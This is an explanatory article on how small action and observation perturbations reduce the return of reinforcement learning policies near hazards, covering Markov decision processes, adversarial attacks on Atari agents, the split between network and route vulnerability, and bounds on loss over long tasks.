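# Sensitivity of Reinforcement Learning Policies to Small Action Perturbations in Hazardous Environments

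## Policies, returns and perturbed actions

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent (a program that makes decisions) by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. The agent usually practises in a simulator, which carries out its chosen actions exactly. Outside the simulator, a motor can deliver slightly less torque than commanded, or someone can bump the machine. Sensitivity to action perturbations is how much such small differences reduce the agent's total reward. A vacuum cleaner in an empty room would lose almost none of its reward, while a robot walking along a ledge may lose all of it to errors of the same size.

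### The decision process

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that this action leads to state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$. A table can store the policy for a small problem, while large problems use a function approximator, usually a neural network with weights $\theta$, to compute it.

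The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps over which the return is counted. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) with a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. The discount also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and steps of a tenth of a second, it looks about two seconds ahead, and harm that occurs much later has little effect on the return.

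Three quantities built on the return come up constantly. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ from then on. The advantage is the difference between them,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

so it measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

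Suppose a cart is on a ledge, two moves from its goal. It can move forward, wait, or swerve off the ledge. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, going over the edge gives −10, and either one ends the episode. Every other move gives 0, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. The policy always moves forward. The value is 10 one move from the goal, so it is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ two moves from the goal. Waiting once has an action value of $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ and an advantage of −0.9. Swerving has an action value of −10 and an advantage of −19. Each is a single wrong action, but swerving lowers the return about 21 times as much as waiting.

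### Chosen and executed actions

The action the policy chose at step $t$ is $a_t$, and the action the machine carried out is $\tilde a_t$. An action perturbation is any difference between the two.

Most perturbations have ordinary causes. Actuators, the motors and valves that turn commands into motion, have noise, calibration errors and hard limits beyond which a stronger command has no effect. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark for testing agents under disturbance, groups all of these as action shifts. Gears also wear and deliver less torque per command, and commands arrive late. Outside forces such as wind are strictly speaking changes to the environment, but they can have the same effect as a changed action. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, point out that an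 unexpectedly heavy robot moves as if an opponent were pushing against it. Training algorithms also perturb actions deliberately, adding exploration noise so that the agent can find better ones. PPO, a widely used algorithm, draws each action from a bell curve centred on the network's output, so during training the agent hardly ever executes the exact action at the centre.

Action perturbations can be random or adversarial. Random perturbations are drawn from a probability distribution that takes no account of the harm they do, while an adversary chooses perturbations within a fixed limit to lower the return. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, write the executed action as $\tilde a_t = a_t + \delta_t$, where no component of $\delta_t$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size. The nominal return is the return when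 $\delta_t = 0$ throughout, and the worst-case return is the lowest that an adversary can force within its limit. The worst-case return is useful even when there is no adversary, because it is also a lower bound on the return under random perturbations within the same limit.

The strongest adversary plans ahead. It may use several perturbations that look harmless to steer the agent to a place where the next one does harm. Nie and colleagues note that finding this adversary amounts to a second reinforcement learning problem, with the policy as part of the environment. Adversaries that need less computation follow fixed rules. Chen and colleagues use ones that subtract part of the chosen command, rotate a two-dimensional command while keeping its strength, or remove the part that points towards the goal.

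Perturbations also differ in timing. A shove happens once, a noisy motor errs at every step, and a miscalibrated one may carry the same offset for a whole episode. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, lets disturbances act at every step, once per episode or at intervals. Errors that recur at every step can be independent of one another or correlated over time, and correlated errors can move a system much further. *Colored Noise in PPO* (Hollenstein, Martius and Piater, 2023) gives the example of a robot whose actions are velocities. Under independent ("white") noise, the robot keeps changing direction and stays near its starting point, while under strongly correlated ("red") noise it wanders far away. If nothing corrects them, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 add up over 100 steps to a typical displacement of $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} =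 1$, whereas a constant error of 0.1 adds up to 10.

When actions are discrete, such as left, right or stay, a perturbation can't add a small number to the action, so it replaces the whole action with a random or earlier one. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a paper about a test suite of video games, introduced "sticky actions", in which the game has a fixed probability of repeating the previously executed action instead of taking the new one. Unlike with a delay, where the old action continues until the delay has passed, the new action may take effect immediately.

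### What "small" means

For a bounded perturbation of a continuous action, "small" means that $\epsilon$ is small compared with the action's range. For Gaussian noise, it means that the standard deviation is small, but individual draws can exceed it. With a standard deviation of 0.1, about a third of draws are larger than 0.1 in magnitude. Actions outside the allowed range are then clipped to its boundary. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example with a noise scale as large as 1.7 on a range of −1 to 1, where so many samples end up on the boundary that the result resembles switching between full forward and full reverse. For a one-off perturbation, "small" may mean only that it is rare (one step out of $H$). For a replaced action, it means that the probability of replacement is low, though the replacement can be the worst action in the action set.

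An error of up to 0.1 on a motor range of −1 to 1 and a 10% chance of a random move can displace the action equally on average but carry different risks. Suppose the policy commands 0. Noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 displaces the action by 0.05 on average, as does replacing the action 10% of the time with a random value between −1 and 1. But the largest possible error is 0.1 with the noise and 1 with the replacement. If an error of more than 0.3 towards the edge sends a robot off a ledge, the noise cannot cause a fall in a single step, while random replacement has a 3.5% chance of causing one at each step. Over a ledge 100 steps long, random replacement makes the robot fall with a probability of about 97%.

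Tessler and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the strength of two different disturbances. In the first, which they liken to a sudden push, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$. In the second, which they liken to a constant force, the machine executes $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha \bar a$, a blend of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the blend moves a command on the range −1 to 1 by at most 0.2, and it can do so at every step.

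### Observations, dynamics and parameters

Action perturbations are one of several things that can go wrong between training and use.

| What changes | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Executed action | $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, \tilde a_t)$ | A motor overshoots |
| Observation | $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde o_t)$ with $\tilde o_t \neq s_t$ | A joint sensor is noisy |
| Dynamics | $s_{t+1} \sim \tilde P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$ | The floor is slippery |
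| Policy parameters | $a_t \sim \pi_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(\cdot \mid s_t)$ | Rounding alters the network's weights |

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies rounding, pruning (deleting parts of a network) and differences in hardware as changes to how the policy runs. With a deterministic policy, such a change produces the same wrong action whenever the agent returns to the same state, so the errors don't average out the way independent motor noise can.

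An observation error affects the environment only through the policy. The size of the resulting action error depends on how steeply the policy's output changes with its input, and therefore on approximator vulnerability. A perturbed action affects the environment directly, so it can ruin even a policy stored exactly in a table if the behaviour itself is fragile (intrinsic vulnerability).

As with motors and random moves, equal amounts of noise in actions and observations are not directly comparable. Wibowo and colleagues recompute results from Gu and colleagues for PPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut the return by 34% when added to the actions and by 84% when added to the observations. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) explain in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* that action noise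 passes through the environment's dynamics before it affects the next state, so its nominal size is a poor guide to the size of its effect. The results therefore don't show that the policy is two and a half times as sensitive to its sensors as to its motors.

### Absorbing action noise into the dynamics

Wibowo and colleagues file action noise under changed dynamics, while Chen and colleagues give it a category of its own. Both are defensible. Suppose the executed action depends only on the chosen one, through a fixed distribution $\rho(\tilde a \mid a)$. An agent that chooses $a$ in state $s$ then lands in $s'$ with probability

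$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = \int_A P(s' \mid s,\tilde a)\, \rho(\tilde a \mid a)\, d\tilde a ,$$

which is the formula that Bordne and Biedenkapp give. For discrete actions a sum takes the place of the integral. The reward averages in the same way, $R'(s,a) = \int_A R(s,\tilde a)\,\rho(\tilde a \mid a)\,d\tilde a$. The result is another Markov decision process with the same states and actions, and the standard theory applies to it unchanged.

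On the ledge, let a move drawn evenly from the three options replace the cart's choice with probability 0.1. "Forward" now goes forward with probability 0.933, and it waits or swerves with probability 0.033 each. The value of the always-forward policy drops from 9 to about 7.7. If an adversary chooses the replacement it always picks the swerve, and the value drops to about 5.5. (An adversary with a fixed rule fits the formula too, once $\rho$ may also depend on $s$.)

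So a policy trained without noise but deployed with it runs in a process it never trained in. The best policy for the new process may be different, perhaps taking a longer route away from the edge.

The formula holds only if $\rho$ does not depend on the past. Sticky actions, delays and correlated noise violate this condition because they make the executed action depend on earlier actions or noise. The usual fix is to add the missing information to the state, such as the last executed action or the queue of pending commands. If the agent can observe this information, the problem is again an ordinary Markov decision process.

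Observation noise generally has no such repair, because the agent can no longer choose its action according to the true state. Suppose a sensor reports $\tilde o \sim \nu(\cdot \mid s)$. A reading of 20 centimetres from the edge might come from a true distance of 10 or of 30, and earlier readings help to tell which. The latest reading therefore omits relevant information, and the task becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a good agent has to maintain a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Murphy describes computing the optimal policy for such a process as "wildly intractable". Some observation errors are harmless, such as a known constant offset that the agent can subtract. A fixed policy that reacts only to the latest reading acts as if it were the randomised policy $\pi'(a \mid s) = \int \pi(a \mid \tilde o)\,\nu(\tilde o \mid s)\,d\tilde o$.

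### Hazards

A hazard, or failure set, is a set of states that are very harmful to enter or that end the episode, such as the air beyond the ledge or a robot lying on its side. Designers can build a hazard into the reward as a large penalty, or end the episode there, which forfeits all later rewards. They can also track a separate cost $c_t$ and require its expected sum to stay below a budget $d$, as Chen and colleagues do for their safety tasks. Tracking the cost separately can reveal safety differences that don't appear in the task score. In their test of a robot arm opening a drawer under altered conditions, two training methods both reached 99.6% on the task, but one kept the strain on the arm's joints within budget in 84% of episodes and the other in none. Hazards can also make a perturbation more harmful. In the same benchmark, delays cut the score in a simulated locomotion task by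 about two-thirds, because a late action in a balancing gait causes a fall and not just slower progress. A fall can also become certain some time before it happens, so the states to watch include those just outside the hazard that are no longer viable, meaning that no sequence of actions can keep the agent out of it.

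## Two sources of vulnerability: the neural network and the chosen route

A robot can fall off a ledge because its neural network turns a slight sensor error into a large swerve, or because its policy keeps so close to the edge that even a slight swerve takes it over. Researchers studied the first cause for several years before they separated it from the second.

By the mid-2010s they knew that changes too faint for a person to see could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, found the same weakness in agents. They trained policies for four Atari video games with three algorithms, then altered the images that the finished policies received. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$:

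$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is the policy's preferred action, and $J$ is a loss that rises as the network gives $y$ less weight. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 cut the return by half or more in many cases. Neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so saving the altered image in that format makes it identical to the original. In one Pong example, the agent chose a good move given the original image but missed the ball given the altered one.

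Such tiny changes matter because they add up across many inputs. The network's input was four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Near a given image, a network behaves roughly like a linear function $w \cdot x$, and the attack shifts its output by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If every weight has size 1, the shift is $0.001 \times 28{,}224 \approx 28$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the output by $0.001 \times \sqrt{28{,}224} \approx 0.17$.

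Perturbations computed for one policy also harmed other policies, though less severely, including those trained with a different algorithm. All of this suggested that the network was the source of the vulnerability. The obvious remedy was a smoother network, in which small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output.

### A fragile policy without a network

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, argued that a smoother network would solve only part of the problem. They distinguished vulnerability in the function approximator from an intrinsic weakness of the policy, which remains even when the agent perceives its surroundings perfectly. They removed the network to show that this intrinsic weakness exists on its own.

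Their agent moves around a gridworld, a small board of cells, using a policy stored in a table. Entering a trap gives a reward of −1, and reaching the target gives +1 and ends the game. The discount factor is 0.9. With correct observations, the optimal policy reaches the target easily. An adversary then reports one of the four neighbouring cells in place of the true one, so the agent looks up the move for the reported cell but makes it from its true cell.

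Suppose a trap is directly above the agent, but the way up from the cell to its left is clear, so the table's entry for that cell is "up". If the adversary reports the left-hand cell as the agent's position, the agent moves up into the trap, even though the table's entry for that cell is correct.

Zhang and colleagues find the worst adversary by solving a second Markov decision process, with the agent's fixed policy as part of the environment. Its states are the true cells, and the adversary's action is the cell $\hat s$ that it reports. Its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, plus a large penalty for reporting a cell outside the permitted set. The board moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

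$$\hat P(s' \mid s,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\,P(s' \mid s,a),$$

because the agent chooses its action for $\hat s$ and carries it out in $s$. The optimal policy of this second process is the worst adversary for the agent. On a small grid a computer can find it exactly.

In the example, the adversary repeatedly drives the agent into a trap and permanently keeps it from the target. The paper gives the agent's return as minus infinity, which must be the undiscounted value. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 1 at every step adds up to $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$, and a penalty at every second step to about −5.3. With or without discounting, the agent goes from success to endless penalties, even though the example involves no approximation error.

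The agent's lack of memory contributes to the failure. When Zhang and colleagues fixed this adversary and let the agent use its past observations and moves, a planning program found a controller with eight memory states that avoided almost all of the damage. An agent that remembers where it was and which way it moved can often work out that a report is false. But the controller was built for one unchanging adversary, and a new adversary might defeat it.

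### Two routes home

A misreported cell is a large error on a small board. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, give an example that works with small errors too, as motivation for a training method that estimates a policy's worst-case return. Two policies both bring an agent home without hitting a rock. One passes close to a bomb and the other stays well away from it. The argument goes as follows:

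1. Without perturbations, the two policies earn the same return.
2. Their networks are equally smooth, so an observation error of a given size changes the action by at most $\delta$ in either case.
3. Beside the bomb, a change of $\delta$ in the action can carry the agent into it. On the other route it cannot.
4. Hitting the bomb costs far more than a slight detour.

The worst-case returns therefore differ even though the nominal returns and the smoothness are equal, so a designer who measures only those two quantities will not see the difference.

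The third premise is the one to dispute, because it depends on the size of $\delta$. A smoother network makes $\delta$ smaller and might make both routes safe. But smoothing has a limit, because a policy can't steer around anything unless its action changes with its position. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) illustrates the extreme case with a three-state environment. The ordinary optimal policy earns no reward once an adversary misreports the states. A policy that acts at random in every state is unaffected and still earns some reward, but it performs poorly when the observations are correct.

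If the error is in the motor, the second premise drops out, and no amount of smoothing reduces $\delta$.

### Multiplying the two effects

The chain rule of calculus puts the two effects into one formula. Take a deterministic policy with continuous actions, and let the agent be in state $s$ but observe $o = s + \eta$. The expected return then changes by approximately

$$\Delta Q \approx \underbrace{\frac{\partial Q^\pi(s,a)}{\partial a}}_{\text{return per change in action}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi(o)}{\partial o}}_{\text{action per change in observation}} \times\ \eta .$$

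The true state $s$ stays fixed in the first factor, because a sensor error doesn't move the robot. Some early attack programs mistakenly varied the state in both places. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found that the corrected version did more damage. One attack in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still passes the gradient of the estimated value back through the policy network.

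Suppose a robot's steering command changes by 2 units per metre of error in its measured position, and each unit of steering error reduces the return by 30. A position error of 5 centimetres then changes the command by 0.1 and reduces the return by 3. With a network four times as smooth, whose command changes by only 0.5 units per metre, the same position error reduces the return by 0.75. If the motor itself adds 0.1 to the command, the error doesn't come from the observation, and the formula gives a loss of 3 for both networks.

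It is safer to measure sensitivity by finite changes, meaning how far the action moves and how much return that movement loses, than by derivatives of $Q$. At the best action, $Q$ often has a smooth maximum, where its slope is zero and the return lost to a small error depends on how sharply $Q$ curves. At a ledge, $Q$ drops abruptly and has no derivative. With discrete actions, a perturbation matters if it flips the policy's choice, and the return lost is the difference in advantage between the two actions. For the cart on the ledge in the previous section, a flip from "forward" to "wait" loses 0.9 and a flip to "swerve" loses 19.

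The gridworld also shows that these factors do not match the two sources exactly. It uses a table instead of a neural network, yet a one-cell error often changes the move completely because neighbouring cells require different moves. Doing the task well therefore requires some abrupt changes in action, and approximator vulnerability is the abruptness beyond that.

A guarantee that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 has the same product form. The loss from the worst observation attack is at most a constant $\alpha$ times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, where

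$$\alpha = 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max |R| .$$

This supports smoothing the network, but $\alpha$ is the same for every policy in a given environment, so the bound cannot distinguish the route beside the bomb from the route away from it. The bound is also loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800, but no two returns can differ by more than 200, so the guarantee is informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about 1%.

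### Do the two factors separate?

One objection to the formula is that $Q^\pi$ already contains the network, because it depends on how the policy reacts later. After a shove, a rough network may react badly to the unfamiliar position. If sensor errors continue, an adversary can exploit every later reaction as well. Liang and colleagues write the worst-case action value as

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big],$$

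where $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that an observation error can make the policy choose in the next state. A rougher network usually enlarges this set, which lowers the value of every action that leads there. So the network's roughness affects both factors.

Smoothness can do harm in the same way. Let $x$ be a robot's distance from the centre of a path, and let its policy steer back by $kx$ at each step. A small $k$ makes the policy smooth. If the motor adds a constant error of 10 centimetres per step, the robot drifts until its correction cancels the error, at $x = 0.1/k$ metres. With $k = 0.5$ it settles 20 centimetres off centre. With $k = 0.1$ it settles a full metre off. The smoother policy is less sensitive to a single sensor error and five times as sensitive to the motor error. (In some systems the loop of policy and environment is chaotic and amplifies any small difference,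 wherever it came from.)

The objection therefore holds against a step-by-step product. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) separates the two sources by treating an attack as replacing the whole policy. As with random sensor noise, showing the agent $h(s)$ in place of $s$ gives it another policy, $\pi_h(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid h(s))$. The original policy, including any roughness in its network, determines which replacement policies the adversary can reach. The environment determines the return of each one, and the worst-case return is the lowest among them. Action perturbations fit the same scheme, except that the limit on the action error determines the reachable set directly.

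A policy can thus have either weakness without the other:

| | Route far from hazards | Route past a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth network** | A cart crosses the middle of a wide hall. Small sensor and motor errors shift it slightly and cost almost nothing. | A cart steers gently along a ledge. Small sensor errors hardly change its steering, but a small push can send it over. |
| **Rough network** | A vacuum cleaner in an empty room mistakes a patch of light for a wall and turns around. It loses time. Small motor errors cost little. | A cart on a ledge mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and swerves over the edge. A small push can also send it over. |

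The damage in the lower left cell is mild only if the errors are occasional. HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, can fall without ending the episode. Even so, an adversary that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2021 to perturb the runner's observations made it run backwards, and its return dropped from 7,117 to −660.

### Where the network is probably the main cause

Atari games played from pixels are the clearest case. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and chooses the highest, against an attack that could change each pixel by at most 1/255. In Pong, the attack lowered an ordinary agent's score from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. Another agent, trained with a penalty that discouraged its preferred action from changing between similar images, scored 21 with and without the attack. Both agents played the same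 game and scored the same without the attack, so the difference most likely comes from the network. The same training was less effective in BankHeist, where the attack lowered the ordinary agent's score from 1,308 to 56 and the penalty-trained agent's from 1,245 to 1,006.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, go further and attribute nearly all of the weakness to approximation. If a perturbed observation never changes which action is best, the optimal policy still chooses that action, so any fragility must come from errors in learning the policy. Ordinary training makes such errors likely because it reduces the average error in the estimated action values. A function can be accurate on average and still have narrow spikes of wrong values close to almost every state. The agent seldom lands on a spike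 by chance, but an adversary can search for the nearest one. Li and colleagues therefore trained agents to reduce the largest error, and on four Atari games those agents scored about the same with and without an attack.

Their assumption fails in the gridworld because neighbouring cells require different moves. Li and colleagues reply that such states are rare in complex tasks. They prove that in a task with finitely many actions, these states lie close to points where two actions tie for best or where the action values jump. They estimate that the share of such states shrinks like $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the state.

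That estimate applies when ties occur only at isolated points. But if "left" is best in one region and "right" in the next, and the values vary continuously, the ties form a boundary between the regions, and the share shrinks only in proportion to $\epsilon$. An adversary that plans ahead can also steer the agent towards this boundary. The result covers only observation errors. An optimal policy has no such protection against a motor that carries out a different action from the one the policy chose.

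In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2022) found that separately trained Atari networks share weaknesses. Korkmaz computed a damaging change to the image in one randomly chosen state, added it to every image of another episode, and measured the harm on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the score from always taking the worst action). With one of the two methods for computing the change, harm ranged from 0.52 in TimePilot to 1.0 in Pong. Random noise of the same size never caused harm above 0.08. Changes computed in a different game caused harm between 0.31 and 0.99. Even policies trained to resist attacks were vulnerable to changes computed from ordinary policies for the same game, with harm of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong.

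A linear policy shows how one change can work in many states. Suppose the policy gives each action $a$ a score $w_a \cdot s$ and takes the action with the highest score. Adding a multiple of $w_b$ to the input then raises the score of action $b$ by the same amount in every state. Something similar happened in JamesBond, where one fixed change did far more harm (0.61) than a new one for each image (0.10). The fixed change kept pushing the agent towards a single action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. The harm depended both on the network choosing the wrong action and on the obstacles in the agent's way.

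Korkmaz attributes the shared weaknesses to the training environments, whose images contain patterns that help in choosing actions but are easy to disturb. This is still approximator vulnerability, because the disturbance does not change the rules of the game or the true positions in it. However, it can be hard to locate the failure more precisely. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a learned model of their environment, notes that most earlier attack studies do not identify which part of such a model fails.

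Changes to an image can harm a policy without being tailored to it. In Korkmaz (2023), *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, rotating the BankHeist image by 1.4 degrees did as much harm as a tailored attack (0.997 against 0.982), and shifting the JamesBond image by one pixel did more (0.87 against 0.45). Training against tailored attacks sometimes made policies more vulnerable, and some changes in brightness that barely affected an ordinary policy made a specially trained one collapse. However, blurring the BankHeist image ruined the ordinary policy (0.98) but left one of the specially trained policies almost untouched (0.003). A policy that is smooth for changes of 1/255 per pixel is not guaranteed to withstand a one-pixel shift, because the shift can turn a pixel at the edge of an object from black to white.

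Smoothing achieves less on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright. In the 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues, the strongest attack on its observations cut the return of an ordinary policy from 3,167 to 636 and that of a smoothed one from 3,705 to 1,076. More smoothing did not solve the problem, and the strongest setting lowered the return to 1,436 even without an attack. Hopper's observation has only 11 numbers, so an attack can combine far fewer small changes than in Atari. Hopping also leaves little room for a mistimed push. Both suggest that much of the remaining loss is intrinsic. But Hopper's states are continuous, so no exact table of its policy exists for comparison, and leftover roughness in the network could explain part of the loss.

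## What a wrong action costs over a long task

The return an agent loses to wrong actions depends on how many it takes, where it takes them and how much each one reduces the return. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity that combines these factors exactly. They wanted to know how much an update improves a policy, but the identity also holds for changes that make it worse.

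### The performance-difference identity

Let $\pi$ be the original policy and $\tilde\pi$ the perturbed agent, whose executed action $\tilde a_t$ may differ from the one $\pi$ chose. Let $J$ be the expected return from the start. Over $H$ steps without discounting,

$$J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\big[A^\pi_t(s_t,\tilde a_t)\big].$$

The left side is the change in return. On the right, $A^\pi_t(s_t,\tilde a_t)$ is the executed action's advantage under the original policy, assuming no further perturbations. It depends on $t$ because the same mistake usually lowers the return less when fewer steps remain. The expectation averages over the states that the perturbed agent reaches, which may differ from those it would reach without perturbations.

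The proof is short. Let $V_t(s)$ be the return that the original policy would earn from state $s$ between step $t$ and the end. Follow one run of the perturbed agent and add up

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big[r_t + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - V_t(s_t)\big].$$

Every value except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. The last value, $V_H$, is zero because no reward remains. The sum is therefore the return of the run minus $V_0(s_0)$, the original policy's expected return from the same start. Given the state and the executed action, the average of each bracket is the advantage, $Q_t(s_t,\tilde a_t) - V_t(s_t)$. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) goes through the discounted version line by line, with each term multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

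The proof does not require the perturbations to be small, random or independent. It also covers a constant offset and an adversary that plans ahead, as long as the environment responds only to the current state and the executed action.

The cart on the ledge provides a check. Two moves from the goal, waiting has an advantage of −0.9 and swerving −19; one move from the goal, they have advantages of −1 and −20. If a random move replaces the cart's choice with probability 0.1, each of these wrong moves happens with probability 1/30, so the expected advantage is −0.66 in the farther state and −0.70 in the nearer one. With discounting, the perturbed cart visits the farther state 1.03 times on average and the nearer one 0.89 times. Multiplying the expected advantages by these visits gives a total loss of about 1.3, which lowers the value from 9 to 7.7, matching the figure given earlier.

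Using the undisturbed cart's discounted visits, 1 and 0.9, would give almost the same loss. Kakade and Langford show that when another policy's action replaces the original one with a small probability $\alpha$, the error from using the undisturbed visits shrinks like $\alpha^2$. When perturbations are frequent or persistent, the policy can visit quite different states than it would without them.

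### Linear and quadratic growth

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent takes a wrong action with probability $e$ at each step. A mistake at step $t$ can't cost more than the reward still to come, which is at most $H-t$. The identity then limits the loss to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} e\,(H-t) = \frac{eH(H+1)}{2} \le eH^2 .$$

A task twice as long has twice as many chances for a mistake and twice as much reward at stake, so the bound roughly quadruples.

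Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the quadratic bound for policies that learn to copy an expert. After a first mistake, their agents may keep making mistakes because they reach states that the expert never demonstrated. The bound still holds because the chance of ever making a first mistake is at most $eH$, and the agent then loses at most $H$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which the loss reaches $eH^2$, and such an example needs only three states. The loss reaches this size if the agent makes all its mistakes at the start, with probability $eH$, and each one forfeits the whole task. If the same mistakes are equally likely at every step, the loss is about half as large.

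Most mistakes are less serious. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define a recoverability parameter, written $m$ here, as the largest loss from any single wrong action:

$$m = \max_{s,a,t}\ \big[Q^\pi_t(s,\pi(s)) - Q^\pi_t(s,a)\big]_+ .$$

The plus sign means that an action better than the policy's own counts as zero. No term in the identity can be worse than $-em$, so the total loss is at most $emH$. The loss reaches this bound when every mistake loses exactly $m$. If $m$ stays the same as $H$ grows, the loss grows only linearly in $H$. If one mistake can forfeit everything, $m$ is as large as $H$ and the bound is quadratic again.

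Ross and colleagues explain that for $m$ to stay constant, the policy must return within a few steps of a mistake to roughly where it would have been without it. For example, if 80% of a mistake's effect remains after each step, the total loss is on the order of $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ steps' reward, however long the task is.

The quadratic bound also relies on a longer task offering more reward. If the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing on the way, even fatal mistakes reduce the expected total reward by at most $eH$. With discounting, $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$, so the bounds become $e/(1-\gamma)^2$ and $em/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, these are $10{,}000e$ and $100em$.

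Both bounds based on the identity need an error rate that is valid in the states the perturbed agent visits. A faulty motor often errs at about the same rate everywhere, but a policy's own mistakes may be rare in familiar states and common elsewhere. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, account for this with a factor $C$, the largest ratio in any state of the perturbed agent's visits to the undisturbed agent's. If $e$ is measured in undisturbed runs, the loss is at most the smaller of $CemH$ and $eH^2$. If the perturbed agent reaches a state that the undisturbed one never visits, $C$ is infinite and only the quadratic bound is left.

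Better training can sometimes avoid quadratic growth by lowering $e$ as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues prove that this is possible when a single policy, used at every time step, copies a deterministic expert, because a suitable loss function controls the chance of any mistake in a whole run. Better training doesn't lower the error rate of a worn motor.

### Three corridors

An agent walks for 1,000 steps and earns 1 for each step it completes, so the nominal return is 1,000. At each step it takes a wrong action with probability $e$. In a wide hall, a wrong action moves the agent slightly sideways but still forward, so it loses nothing. In a narrow passage, a wrong action makes the agent bump into a wall and lose two steps. On a ledge, a wrong action makes the agent fall and earn nothing more.

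| Error rate $e$ | Loss in the hall | Loss in the passage | Loss on the ledge | Chance of surviving the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.2 | 48 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0 | 2 | 368 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 20 | 901 | 0.004% |

The chance of surviving 1,000 steps on the ledge is $(1-e)^{1000}$, where $e$ is the error rate per step. At an error rate of 0.001, the agent makes about one mistake in 1,000 steps on average. This reduces the return by 0.2% in the passage and by 37% on the ledge. To survive the ledge 99% of the time, the agent needs an error rate of about 1 in 100,000.

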